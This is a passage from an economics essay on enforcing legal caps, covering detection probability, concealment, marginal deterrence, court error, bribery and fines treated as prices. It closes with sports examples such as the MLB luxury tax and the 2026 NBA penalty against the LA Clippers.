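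Multiplying all six years of gain by 6.7 would give a fine of $40 million. Multiplying a single year's gain by 1.6 would give a fine of $1.6 million. With the smaller fine, staying in the cartel another year would bring in $1 million at an expected cost of $240,000.

In 29 of its decisions, the Peruvian authority assumed an average detection probability of 54%. If it divides the gain from the whole period of a cartel by that probability, the 54% should be compared with the chance of detection over the whole period, not with the estimate of 25% a year. At 25% a year, a cartel that lasts 3.5 years has a 63% chance of being caught, so 54% may be about right or even low. However, the 25% estimate is an upper limit. If the true yearly chance were 10%, the chance over 3.5 years would be only 31%.

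### Whether certainty deters more than severity

Becker's view that offenders respond more to certainty than to severity rested partly on comparisons between American states.

Nagin considers the comparisons from the 1960s and 1970s too flawed to settle the matter. Crime can also affect punishment, for instance when a wave of offenses fills the prisons and courts shorten sentences. These studies also mixed deterrence with incapacitation, because a state that imprisons more offenders leaves fewer of them free to commit crimes.

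He gives more weight to five later studies in which the threat of prison changed for reasons that are easier to isolate. Three found no effect of harsher punishment on offending. In Richmond, Virginia, longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no visible effect. In Florida, offending did not fall measurably when people turned 18 and moved from juvenile courts to harsher adult ones. In a national survey, young men who reached the adult age in their state raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but their reported behavior did not clearly change.

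The fourth study did find an effect. Californians with two "strikes" faced 25 years or more in prison for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar offenders with only one. However, the extra years in prison probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have. In the fifth study, a randomized trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced a short but almost certain spell in jail.

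Nagin concludes that the first months of a sentence deter more than later ones. If so, whether certainty deters more than severity depends on how severe the punishment already is. Adding five years to a 20-year sentence may add almost no deterrence, while a small penalty for something previously unpunished could add a great deal. Many caps carry fines that are small compared with the gain from a violation, so evidence about long prison sentences is a weak argument against raising those fines.

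The evidence that a higher chance of detection deters crime comes mainly from policing. When terrorism alerts brought more police to the area around the National Mall in Washington (about 50% more, according to anecdotal reports), crime there fell. In a randomized experiment, doubling patrols at high-crime spots reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. In an earlier review, Nagin found that more police presence consistently deterred crime, whereas lengthening already long sentences had at most a modest effect. Durlauf and Nagin argue that governments could probably reduce crime at no extra cost by moving money from prisons to policing, although they call their conclusions tentative.

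The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) goes further, calling the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". This can't be literally true, because being caught deters nobody if nothing unpleasant follows. Some of the consequences may be informal. People who are arrested can lose their jobs or their friends' respect even if the court is lenient, and those losses depend more on being caught than on the sentence.

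Nagin also limits the claim to apprehension. Certainty of punishment includes the chances of prosecution and conviction, and he finds little evidence about the effect of raising them. A regulator that detects more violations may therefore deter more of them, but the policing studies don't show that faster prosecutions or a lower standard of proof would do the same.

They also do not show that police deter mainly by catching people. An officer on a street corner can prevent a robbery, leaving no offender to arrest. Nagin calls this the police's role as sentinels and considers it the main source of their deterrent effect. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply but frauds rose much less. Exceeding a cap usually resembles fraud more than robbery. A patrol boat may keep crews out of a closed fishing ground, but it will not reveal a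 false weight in a landing report.

### What violators believe about detection

An inspectorate can change the true probability of detection, p, but violators act on their own estimate of it. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reports that people's estimates of risk often, though not always, affect how frequently they break rules. The likelihood of punishment usually matters most, followed by its speed and then its severity. Surveys of perceived risk cannot easily separate cause from effect, because people who break rules and get away with it may conclude that the risk is low.

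Tax authorities can run a cleaner test by sending different letters to randomly chosen taxpayers. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2019) worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Some firms got a standard letter, and others got the same letter plus figures for the probability of an audit and the size of the penalty. Adding the figures raised tax payments by about 6.3% over the following year.

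The firms that received letters paid more, but their response does not fit a simple account of deterrence. Each letter took its figures from a random sample of 50 similar firms, so one firm might be told its audit probability was 8% and another 15%. Firms told of higher probabilities or penalties did not pay measurably more than firms told of lower ones. In a separate group, announcing a 50% chance of an audit instead of 25% made little difference. A later survey found that the figures had lowered firms' estimates of the chance of an audit, which should have led them to pay less.

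Bergolo and colleagues conclude that the letters frightened firms into compliance. They call the firms' disregard for the numbers "probability neglect". This finding fits poorly with the view that certainty deters more than severity, because the firms responded to neither the stated likelihood of detection nor the size of the penalty. An authority might therefore get much of the benefit of inspections, at least for a while, by reminding people that inspections happen.

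Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024), in *How to Improve Small Firms' Payroll Tax Compliance?*, reached a different result in Bulgaria. They told firms that the chance of an audit was 1%, 10%, 40% or 60%, and the tax authority then audited firms at those rates. The 60% letter raised payroll tax payments by $353 a month per firm compared with a neutral letter. Letters with low probabilities also raised payments, but their effect faded after about four months, sooner than that of the 40% and 60% letters. Firms responded more to a high stated probability than to a warning that gave no number, so they were not ignoring probabilities.

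Differences between the two experiments could explain the disagreement. The Uruguayan letters concerned value-added tax, whereas the Bulgarian ones concerned wages that employers and workers often agree to hide. The Bulgarian letters also covered a much wider range of probabilities, but this cannot fully explain the disagreement, because doubling the probability from 25% to 50% had little effect in Uruguay. Most of the response in Bulgaria came from the larger firms in the sample, which may be better at acting on such figures.

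Almost any credible warning seems able to frighten firms into responding quickly, but the Bulgarian results suggest that a lasting response requires a high probability of detection. If an authority relies on fear but rarely inspects, violators may gradually learn how low that probability is. Neither experiment followed firms through years of empty warnings, so it is unknown how quickly they would learn.

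### Sulfur dioxide and groundfish

Two American caps show how much detection methods can vary. In 1990 Congress capped power plants' emissions of sulfur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. Each plant must hold one tradable allowance for every ton it emits. Meters in the chimneys measure emissions continuously, and the plants send the readings to the Environmental Protection Agency. When a meter fails, the plant must fill the gap with estimates deliberately unfavorable to it, so it can't hide emissions by switching off the meter.

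The penalty was $2,000 for each excess ton, rising with inflation, and the plant also had to give up an allowance from the following year. In the program's first years, an allowance usually cost less than $200. A plant that emitted a ton without one would usually save less than $200 and lose about $2,200 if caught. The penalty would therefore have been enough even with a detection probability of 10%, and continuous meters brought that probability close to 100%.

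All 445 generating units covered in 1995, the first year, held enough allowances, and compliance has stayed close to 100% since. The penalty cannot explain all of this compliance. The units emitted about 5.3 million tons in 1995, far below the 8.7 million their allowances permitted, partly because low-sulfur coal had become cheaper. A plant that ran short could also buy allowances from one with a surplus.

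Detection was much weaker in the New England fishery for groundfish (bottom-dwelling species such as cod, haddock and flounder). Dennis King and Jon Sutinen studied it in *Rational Noncompliance and the Liquidation of Northeast Groundfish Resources* (2010), when the rules limited fishing days, catches per trip, nets and fishing areas. From surveys of people in the fishery, they estimated that 12% to 24% of the catch was illegal. The gain from a violation was nearly five times the expected penalty.

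In 2010 the fishery moved most of its boats to a system of catch quotas shared among groups of fishermen. Regulators could compare a boat's reported catch with a fish dealer's reported purchases, but this check works only if the boat and the dealer are independent. Carlos Rafael, a large fleet owner in New Bedford, Massachusetts, also owned the dealership that bought his fish. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to misreporting about 780,000 pounds of fish, often by recording species with tight quotas as species with looser ones. Federal agents caught him by posing as criminals who wanted to buy his business.

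The sulfur program had a fixed number of chimneys, each with a meter and a known owner, while groundfish boats worked out of sight and could land their catch in many ports. Because of these differences, we can't tell how much of the gap in compliance came from the probability of detection alone. But they suggest that a cap is easier to enforce when the thing it limits passes through a few points where someone other than the violator can measure it.

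### Why most people comply when it does not seem to pay

The groundfish figures also pose a problem for the theory. If a violation brought in five times its expected penalty, almost every crew should have cheated whenever it could, yet at least three-quarters of the catch was legal. The economist Winston Harrington, who is not the Harrington of the cartel study, had described the same puzzle in American pollution control in 1988. Inspectors rarely visited firms and usually did not fine the violators they found, but most firms appeared to comply most of the time.

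Tax collection presents a similar puzzle. *Tax Compliance and Enforcement in the Pampas* (2017) notes that people comply more often than the standard model predicts, given the low fines and audit probabilities in most countries. One explanation is that many people think they ought to pay. Bergolo and colleagues suggest that fear is another, citing a survey in which 61% of American taxpayers said fear of an audit significantly influenced their compliance.

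In Harrington's own explanation, which does not depend on conscience or fear, a regulator divides firms into two groups. The first group is firms with a good record, which the regulator inspects rarely and does not fine. A firm caught violating moves to the second group, which faces frequent inspections and real fines, and it can return only after the regulator has found it in compliance. A firm in the second group therefore has two reasons to comply: to avoid the fine and to get back to the first group.

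For example, suppose compliance costs a firm $10,000 a year. The regulator inspects 10% of the first group each year and 50% of the second, where the fine is $15,000. The expected fine is zero in the first group and $7,500 in the second, so a firm that looked only one year ahead would never comply. Suppose also that a second-group firm that passes an inspection has a one-in-five chance of returning to the first group, and that the firm values a dollar next year at 95 cents today. For a firm in the second group, violating every year from then on would cost $150,000 in today's money. Complying whenever it is in the second group and violating whenever it is in the first would cost about $121,000. The firm therefore complies about half the time and never pays a fine.

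This explains how a firm can comply when the expected fine is below the cost of compliance, but not why it would comply all the time. In the example, the firm violates again as soon as it returns to the first group. Higher compliance requires some other motive, or penalties that are larger than the average fine indicates.

Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle favored the second possibility in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006). They found in Norwegian inspection records that firms often committed minor violations, which usually brought only a warning, but rarely committed serious ones, for which authorities could threaten much harsher sanctions. An average over both kinds would show high compliance with the important rules alongside very low fines, even if every firm was responding to the penalty it actually faced.

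## What goes wrong as fines are raised

Even when violators can afford a larger fine, it may lead them to hide more carefully, commit bigger violations or offer officials larger bribes, and courts may hesitate to convict. These effects complicate Becker's argument that rare detection calls for large fines, which suggests that it would be cheaper to fine every violation heavily and inspect less often. Norway departs from this approach by mostly warning minor violators.

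### Violators who pay to hide

In the running example, a firm gains $10 million by exceeding a cap, and the authority punishes 10% of violations. A fine of $120 million deters the firm, because the expected penalty is $12 million. Now suppose that the firm can spend $2 million on falsifying its records, which cuts the chance of punishment to 5%. Violating the cap then costs

$2 million + 0.05 × $120 million = $8 million,

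so the firm comes out $2 million ahead. To deter it again, the fine has to exceed $160 million, or ($10 million − $2 million)/0.05.

A large fine makes the false records worth buying. They save the firm 5% of the fine on average, so they are worth $2 million only if the fine is above $40 million. An authority that switches from frequent inspections and small fines to rare inspections and large ones may therefore reduce p more than it planned.

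Even a $160 million fine may not deter the firm. If the firm could cut the chance of punishment to 1% by spending $5 million, the fine would have to exceed $500 million. If it could make detection impossible for less than $10 million, no fine would deter it.

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best when offenders can pay to avoid detection. A fine goes to the public, while money spent on avoiding detection benefits only the offender. A firm that would gain $30 million from a violation will go ahead whether the fine is $20 million or $120 million, but the larger fine gives it a reason to spend $2 million on false records as well.

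In these examples a higher fine still makes violation less attractive, but by less than the authority expects. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) shows that heavier punishment may increase crime if offenders can hide. This could happen when one act of concealment covers several violations. Suppose a firm could gain $10 million by exceeding the cap at one plant and $3 million at another, and a $5 million system of false records would cut the chance of punishment at each plant from 10% to 2%. If the fine is $32 million per violation, the firm does best by violating openly at the first plant only, which earns it $6.8 million on average. If the fine is $50 million, open violation at the first plant earns only $5 million on average, but secret violation at both plants earns $6 million. The higher fine therefore leads to a second violation, and only a fine above $250 million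 would stop the firm from violating at all.

Cartels can respond in a similar way. *Crime and punishment: When tougher antitrust enforcement leads to higher overcharge* (Jensen, Kvaløy, Olsen and Sørgard, 2013) gives examples of members using private email accounts and unregistered phones, keeping secretaries out of the arrangements and meeting abroad. In the paper's model, a cartel chooses both its overcharge and its spending on concealment, and any member can report the others in return for a lower fine. If fines rise by the same amount for every overcharge, the members have to hide better to keep one another from reporting. This makes detection less likely, so a larger overcharge becomes worth the risk. If fines instead rise more steeply with the overcharge, the cartel charges less. Without leniency for members who report, a higher fine always reduces the overcharge in the model.

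Violators can also adapt to inspections. Chile bans the sale of hake, a threatened fish, each September, when it reproduces. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) randomly varied how vendors were audited and sent mystery shoppers to see who still sold hake during the ban. Audits worked less well when they were frequent or followed a predictable schedule, because vendors learned how to escape the fines. In a shorter account of the trial, they explain that violators learn something about how audits work from each one. Raising p by inspecting more often may therefore achieve less than one would expect from the number of inspections.

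One response is to penalize concealment separately. In the running example, an extra fine of just over $40 million for falsifying records would deter the firm without raising the fine for violators who hide nothing. Raskolnikov's *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* supports treating the two differently, because rational taxpayers choose the kinds of evasion that are hardest to find if every kind carries the same penalty. However, authorities cannot punish every form of concealment. A firm may avoid putting anything incriminating in writing, or fight its case aggressively in court. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* concludes that penalizing some forms of concealment does not necessarily reduce concealment overall or deter more of the original violations.

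An authority can also charge violators less if they report themselves. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection gives an expected fine of $100. If violators who report themselves pay $99, they will prefer to report, and deterrence hardly weakens. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, adds that people who report themselves have no reason to spend money on hiding their violations.

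### When a large violation costs no more than a small one

A maximal fine for every violation also removes the incentive to keep a violation small. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974, first published in 1970) observes that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Economists call this incentive marginal deterrence, and it exists only if the larger offense carries a larger expected penalty.

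Suppose the law allows fines of up to $100 million and the authority punishes 10% of violations. A firm could gain $12 million by exceeding its emissions cap slightly, or $20 million by exceeding it greatly.

| Fine for a slight excess | Fine for a great excess | Firm's average profit from a slight excess | Firm's average profit from a great excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | $2 million | $10 million |
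| $15 million | $100 million | $10.5 million | $10 million |

If the fine is the same for a slight excess and a large one, the firm chooses the large one. Cutting the fine for a slight excess to $15 million makes the firm choose the slight excess instead.

The lower fine fails to deter a second firm, which could gain $6 million from a slight excess and has no use for a larger one. This firm complies when the fine is $100 million but not when it is $15 million. Whether lowering the fine is worthwhile depends on how many firms of each kind there are and how much harm each excess does. The authority faces this trade-off only because of the ceiling on fines. If it could collect $130 million for a slight excess and $210 million for a great one, it would deter both firms.

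Fines based on harm create marginal deterrence automatically. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, each gallon of waste dumped in a lake does $100 of harm, so a polluter who dumps five gallons instead of one faces an expected fine of $500 instead of $100. Marginal deterrence becomes a problem when an authority raises the fine for small violations to the maximum to save on inspections.

The same inspection often reveals both small and large violations, as when an official reads a plant's emissions meter. In those cases the authority can't keep every fine at the maximum and look harder only for large violations. Polinsky and Shavell show that this is a separate reason for graded fines. The authority has to inspect often enough to deter the worst violations, for which the fine is already as high as it can go. At that rate of inspection, fines below the maximum are enough to deter smaller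 violations.

Actual sentences rise with the seriousness of the offense. In *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, Crino, Immordino and Piccolo (2017) ranked the crimes of American prisoners surveyed in 2004 by the offense levels in the federal sentencing guidelines. Each additional level was associated with a sentence about 2.1% longer, and sentences rose with severity in all but two states. This pattern alone is weak evidence about deterrence, because people who simply think that worse crimes deserve worse punishment would produce it too.

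Two other findings are more informative. States with a death penalty law had sentences 20% to 30% longer, even though the sample excluded prisoners serving life or awaiting execution. This fits the theory, since a higher maximum leaves more room for grading the penalties below it. Crino and colleagues found that the difference was larger for more severe crimes, which suggests that it does not just reflect a general preference for harsh sentences. They also found that where sentences rose more steeply with severity, prisoners had on average committed less serious offenses. They acknowledge that the results can be read as causal only if differences in maximum punishment are unrelated to whatever else determines sentences. The survey also covers only people in prison, so it cannot show how many others the steeper penalties deterred or led to commit smaller crimes.

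### Courts that hesitate and courts that make mistakes

A fine can deter only if a court or regulator is willing to impose it. In Andreoni's *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991), the chance of conviction falls as the penalty rises. The court must be sure of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and a judge or juror may want stronger evidence when the penalty is larger because a wrongful conviction would do more harm. Andreoni concludes that maximal penalties for every offense may encourage crime, and that fines should rise with the severity of the violation.

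English juries seem to have behaved this way. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied trials at London's Old Bailey court from 1772 to 1871, while England was abolishing the death penalty for one offense after another. Comparing offenses before and after the change, they found that abolition raised the chance of conviction by 22 percentage points, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018). The chance of conviction rose by about 5 points when the American Revolution stopped England from shipping convicts across the Atlantic, and both effects lasted.

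These results show that harsher penalties can make conviction less likely, but not that they reduce deterrence. If a harsher penalty cut the conviction rate from 80% to 58%, for example, the expected penalty would still rise as long as the new penalty was at least 38% more severe than the old one. A regulator may also be much less reluctant to fine a large company than jurors were to hang a thief, though it may worry about employees who would lose their jobs.

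Courts also make mistakes, and both kinds weaken deterrence. Acquitting a guilty firm makes violation cheaper, while punishing an innocent one makes compliance more expensive. Let p be the chance that the authority examines a given firm, whether or not it has complied, a the chance that it clears a violator it has examined, and c the chance that it punishes a firm that complied. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm violates the cap if

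g > (1 − a − c)pf.

With a 10% chance of examination and a $120 million fine, a violator's expected fine would be $12 million if examinations were always accurate. If examinations wrongly clear 10% of violators and wrongly find 10% of compliant firms in violation, the expected fine is $10.8 million for a violator and $1.2 million for a compliant firm. Violating the cap then adds only $9.6 million to a firm's expected fine, which is less than the $10 million it gains.

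A fine above $125 million would restore deterrence, but it would also raise the average cost of mistakes for a compliant firm to $1.25 million. Polinsky and Shavell point out that compliant firms often far outnumber violators, so protecting them can justify a much lower fine if firms are risk-averse. Some firms may also overcomply. If the scales at a port are unreliable, a crew that faces a ruinous fine for exceeding its quota may stop fishing well before reaching it.

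Raising the standard of proof protects innocent firms but presumably lets more violators go. More accurate measurement can reduce both wrongful fines and missed violations, so it is a better response than a larger fine when the authority can afford it.

### Buying off the enforcer

A violator facing a very large fine may find it cheaper to subvert enforcement than to pay. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, count bribery, intimidation, political pressure and legal delay as "subversion". In their model, escaping a penalty this way costs the firm a fixed amount, X, so a firm facing a fine larger than X pays X instead.

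Suppose the firm in the running example can escape any fine by spending $60 million on lawyers and political allies. At a detection probability of 10%, its expected cost is $6 million whether the fine is $120 million or $1 billion, so it violates the cap. No fine will deter it unless the authority catches more than one violation in six. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that the extreme version of Becker's policy, which they call "boil them in oil", will rarely work.

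Large firms have an advantage because the cost of escaping a fine does not necessarily grow with the firm. If a large firm gains $100 million from its violation and can escape any fine for $60 million, even certain detection will not deter it.

Glaeser and Shleifer use this argument to explain why the United States moved from lawsuits to regulation between 1887 and 1917. Railroads and industrial companies had become far larger than the people who sued them. The financiers Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould each acquired judges and legislators in their fight for control of the Erie railroad, and Gould eventually won by paying larger bribes to more members of the New York legislature. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing.

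Regulation could work better because it relied on smaller, more frequent penalties. Suppose a safety device costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%.

| Rule | When the firm pays | Smallest fine that makes the device worth buying |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | After any accident | $100 million |
| Negligence | After an accident, if it had no device | $50 million |
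| Regulation | When an inspector finds no device (25% chance a year) | $4 million |

A firm that can subvert the authorities for $10 million would do so rather than pay a larger fine, so only the $4 million fine is small enough to be enforced. Regulation has the disadvantage of making firms buy the device even when it does nothing for them. Caps already resemble regulation in that an authority can punish a violation without waiting for harm. But an authority loses this advantage if it inspects so rarely that it needs an enormous fine.

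The historical account fits the model but does not test it against other explanations. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a reply to Shleifer's work, objects that companies can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither is better in every case. In the example, regulation would fail if the firm could capture the inspectorate for $3 million.

Bribery can have a different effect if its price depends on the fine. In Polinsky and Shavell (2001), *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, an official and a violator bargain over the fine they can avoid, so the bribe is a fixed share of it. Officials can also extort money from innocent people by threatening to frame them. In their numerical example, the fine is $10,000 and the chance of detection is 11%, so without corruption the expected penalty is $1,100. If the bribe is 70% of the fine, and an innocent person is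 30% as likely to face extortion as a violator is to be detected, the expected cost of violating instead of complying is

(1 − 0.3) × 0.11 × 0.7 × $10,000 = $539.

Corruption has cut deterrence by more than half, but doubling the fine would still double the $539, because the bribe would grow with it. Raising the fine therefore helps when officials charge a percentage of it, but not when they charge a flat price. Kugler, Verdier and Zenou (2005), in *Organized Crime, Corruption and Punishment*, also find that where bribes are cheap and crime is very profitable, raising sanctions past a certain point leads criminal organizations to corrupt more officials, which lowers their expected punishment and increases crime.

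Larger fines also make bribery harder to prevent. According to Polinsky and Shavell, fining corrupt officials deters bribery only if the official's expected fine is at least as large as the fine the violator would avoid. If the violator's fine is $120 million and the authorities catch one corrupt official in ten, the official's fine would have to be at least $1.2 billion, which no official could pay. The government could instead reward officials for reporting violations, but a reward large enough to compete with the bribe would strongly tempt them to frame innocent firms.

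Honest officials can also respond badly to higher fines. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) considers a government that sees only how many violators an inspector catches, and bases the inspector's pay on that number. Few detections may mean either that few people are breaking the rules or that the inspector is not trying. Monitoring takes effort, so the inspector will do as little of it as possible to reach any given number of detections. Very thorough monitoring deters so many violators that few are left to catch, so the government cannot induce it by paying for detections.

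Raising the fine lowers the highest detection rate the government can induce. If gains from a violation are spread evenly between zero and $20 million, that rate is 50% with a $20 million fine and 25% with a $40 million fine. The highest expected penalty is $10 million in both cases, so doubling the fine achieves nothing. Buechel and Muehlheusser find that deterrence can even fall as punishment becomes more severe. The problem is smaller if inspectors care about preventing violations for its own sake, as many presumably do.

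### Violations that weaken enforcement

The analysis so far has assumed that the strength of enforcement does not depend on how many violations there are or how large they become. But an authority has a limited number of inspectors and usually cannot hire more at short notice. Suppose it can investigate ten violators a year and fines each $50 million. If 20 firms violate a cap, each faces a 50% chance of punishment and an expected fine of $25 million. If 100 firms violate it, the chance falls to 10% and the expected fine to $5 million. A firm that would gain $10 million from a violation therefore complies if few others are cheating but cheats if most are.

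Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, show that the case for graded penalties depends on whether serious violations are widespread or most people comply. During a wave of serious violations, some reduction in the penalty for moderate ones always helps, because it draws people away from the serious ones. When most people comply, the same reduction often does more harm than good, because it tempts them into moderate violations.

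A single violator can have a similar effect if the cap limits power, because exceeding the cap can itself reduce the chance of punishment or the penalty the authority can collect. A company that exceeds a limit on market share gains revenue it can spend on lawyers and lobbying, and its suppliers and customers may become afraid to testify against it. A party that breaks a limit on campaign spending may win the election and appoint the officials who would have investigated it.

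In a hypothetical example, a company considers exceeding a cap on market share by 1 percentage point in the first year, 5 in the second, 10 in the third and 20 in the fourth.

| Excess | Gain that year | Chance of punishment | Penalty the authority can collect | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $2 million | 30% | $50 million | $15 million |
| 5 points | $10 million | 24% | $50 million | $12 million |
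| 10 points | $20 million | 15% | $40 million | $6 million |
| 20 points | $40 million | 5% | $20 million | $1 million |

In each of the first two years, the expected penalty is larger than the gain, but a company that plans ahead will accept those expected losses to reach the later years. It has a 70% chance of reaching the second year unpunished, 53% of reaching the third and 45% of reaching the fourth. Over all four years, the plan earns about $10.7 million on average, assuming that a punished company keeps that year's gain, pays the penalty and has to stay under the cap from then on.

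Stronger enforcement at the end would not stop the company. Raising the legal fine for a 20-point excess would have no effect, because the authority could still collect only $20 million. Even if the authority were certain to punish the company in the fourth year, the plan would still earn about $2 million. But raising the chance of punishment in the first year from 30% to just over 43% would make the whole plan unprofitable.

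This conclusion depends on enforcement weakening as the excess grows, which does not always happen. A large excess is usually easier to notice than a small one, and Stigler expects the state to pursue larger offenses more tenaciously. For a cap on power, therefore, the main danger is that the state cannot prove the case or collect the penalty. Rivals can also limit this danger. Glaeser and Shleifer note that two litigants who are equally able to buy a judge bid against each other, so the price of subversion rises with the stakes.

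If enforcement weakens with size, the authority has to act while the excess is small. It can do this and still keep fines lower for small violations, as marginal deterrence requires, by raising the chance of detection early on. In the illustration, if it caught 90% of companies in the first year, a fine of about $6 million would be enough, because a company that is caught also loses the chance to reach the more profitable years.

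Companies would be less tempted to subvert a $6 million fine than a $50 million one, and a court would be less likely to hesitate over it. Wrongful fines would also cost compliant companies less. However, with frequent checks near the cap, the authority would examine more companies, including some just below it, so it would need to measure market share accurately to avoid punishing companies that had complied.

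## Fines paid as a cost of doing business

Critics often complain that large companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. They mean that a company can and does pay the fine, but still profits from violations because the expected penalty, pf, is smaller than the gain, g.

A firm can treat fines as a cost of doing business even when they look severe. Suppose it gains $10 million each time it exceeds a cap. A $4 million fine leaves the violation profitable even if the authority catches every violator. If the fine is $40 million but the authority punishes only one violation in ten, the firm gains $100 million from ten violations and pays $40 million once. People who hear only about the punished violation might reasonably think the fine harsh, because it is four times the profit from that violation.

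A larger fine would keep a firm with enough money from treating fines as a cost of doing business, but it would not solve the problem of a violator who cannot pay. Paying to continue an activity is also not a sign of failure when an authority expects some people to pay, as when a city charges drivers $20 to enter its center.

### Prices and sanctions

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal economist Robert Cooter defined a price as what someone pays for doing something permitted and a sanction as what someone suffers for doing something forbidden. They affect behavior differently because only a sanction makes costs jump at the legal limit.

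Suppose a plant is allowed to emit 1,000 tons of a pollutant. If it can buy the right to emit more at $50 a ton, the 1,001st ton costs $50. If exceeding the limit instead carries a $50,000 fine, that ton costs $50,000. An authority that sets a price slightly too low will get too much pollution, but a fine only has to be large enough to deter violations. Cooter therefore favors prices when officials can measure the harm, and sanctions when they know what behavior they want but can't measure the harm.

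The website Living Economics adds in its summary of Cooter that most people obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction, so choosing the right standard may matter more than setting the exact penalty. But some people treat the sanction as a price and multiply it by the chance of getting caught. If the authority catches one violator in ten, a plant operator who reasons this way expects costs to jump by $5,000 at the limit instead of $50,000.

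Major League Baseball lets teams exceed its payroll threshold, which was $241 million in 2025, if they pay a luxury tax. The tax rate rises with the size of the excess and with the number of consecutive years a team has paid. The Los Angeles Dodgers had a taxable payroll of $417.3 million in 2025, according to CBS Sports' *Dodgers rack up record-smashing $169 million luxury tax bill*. They owed $169.4 million in tax, or about 96 cents for each dollar over the threshold, and won the World Series for the second year running. Eight other teams paid the tax, including the New York Mets, who owed $91.6 million and missed the playoffs, according to Associated Press' *Dodgers to pay record $169M luxury tax*.

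A luxury tax raises money and discourages some spending, but it can't keep every payroll below the threshold. Fifteen teams have incurred $1.63 billion in luxury tax since 2003, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Los Angeles Dodgers to pay record $169 million luxury tax*. The owners now want a salary cap instead. DiamondCentric's *MLB's New Salary Cap Proposal Could Make Looming Lockout Even More Complicated* (2026) puts the proposed limit at $258.2 million, $159 million less than the Dodgers' 2025 payroll. The league offered to delay the cap until 2028 because teams had already committed too much money for next season, according to Associated Press' *MLB proposes delaying salary cap implementation to 2028 in talks with players* (2026). The players' union still refused, and the league locked the players out on December 2, 2026.

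Teams cannot pay to exceed a hard cap like football's, so they have a reason to pay players in ways that do not count toward it. The league therefore also has to detect and punish hidden payments.

### The Los Angeles Clippers

The National Basketball Association bars teams from giving players anything of value outside their contracts or arranging for someone else to do so. In September 2026 it punished the Los Angeles Clippers for breaking this rule.

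Wachtell Lipton, the law firm that investigated the LA Clippers for the NBA, found that the team had steered four companies that did business with it into endorsement deals with its star player, Kawhi Leonard (*Summary Report of Independent Investigators Concerning the LA Clippers and Kawhi Leonard*, 2026). Three of the deals paid Leonard $18 million by August 2021. The fourth, with the sustainability company Aspiration, promised $48 million in cash and shares over four years. Leonard did very little in return. Under the first three deals, the investigators could confirm only that he had visited a military base and signed some memorabilia.

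The league fined the team $30 million, suspended its owner, Steve Ballmer, for a year, and took away its first-round draft picks from 2029 to 2033. It also suspended two executives and fined Leonard $700,000, as Hong reported in *Clippers fined $30 million as owner Steve Ballmer is suspended* (2026). The Clippers at first threatened legal action, but on September 13 Ballmer announced that the team would comply and had paid the fine, according to ABC News' *Steve Ballmer backs down on NBA punishment* (2026). Leonard's trade to the Toronto Raptors went through the next day.

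A league may still reduce a penalty after imposing it. FanSided's *The Clippers may have surrendered to the NBA* (2026) cites the Minnesota Timberwolves, who lost five first-round picks in 2000 over secret contracts with the player Joe Smith. The NBA later gave two of them back, one in return for a promise not to contest the penalty.

Leonard's fine was about 4% of the $18 million from the first three deals, so he would have profited even if detection had been certain. The investigators attributed the demands for money to his uncle and business manager, Dennis Robertson. Beck reported in *The Clippers Are Screwed. The NBA Can Exhale* (2026) that officials from rival teams were unimpressed by that distinction, and that one of them called the penalty "a slap on the wrist".

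The team's own gain is much harder to estimate. The payments to Leonard were a cost of the scheme, whoever bore it. The Clippers gained the value of keeping a star happy without using cap room, minus whatever they spent on the arrangement. They paid two of the companies $10 million each in consulting fees before those companies signed with Leonard, and a witness told the investigators that one company's consulting agreement was a sham meant to fund the endorsement. Nobody has published a figure for what the team earned in extra wins, ticket sales or sponsorship, so it is impossible to say whether $30 million would have been enough on its own.

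The league had already fined the Clippers $250,000 in 2015 for helping to arrange an endorsement deal for another player, DeAndre Jordan. A team that expected a similar fine the next time had almost nothing to fear, although the Minnesota case showed that the league could impose much harsher penalties. Detection was also slow. The league questioned the Clippers about Leonard in 2019 but did not reach a finding. It opened the investigation that led to the penalties only after the journalist Pablo Torre reported on the Aspiration deal in September 2025, five years after the first payments. In the meantime, a Clippers executive had written emails that made it look as if the companies had asked to meet Leonard.

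NBA commissioner Adam Silver said that breaking these rules had to have "competitive consequences," according to ESPN's *NBA weighed precedent before punishing Clippers in salary cap case* (2026). Clippers owner Steve Ballmer is the richest owner in the league, so the lost draft picks probably matter more to the team than the money.

### A fine that increased violations

A small fine can encourage the behavior it is meant to deter. In Haifa, Israel, some parents regularly collected their children late from day care, so a teacher had to stay behind. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested whether a fine would reduce late pickups.

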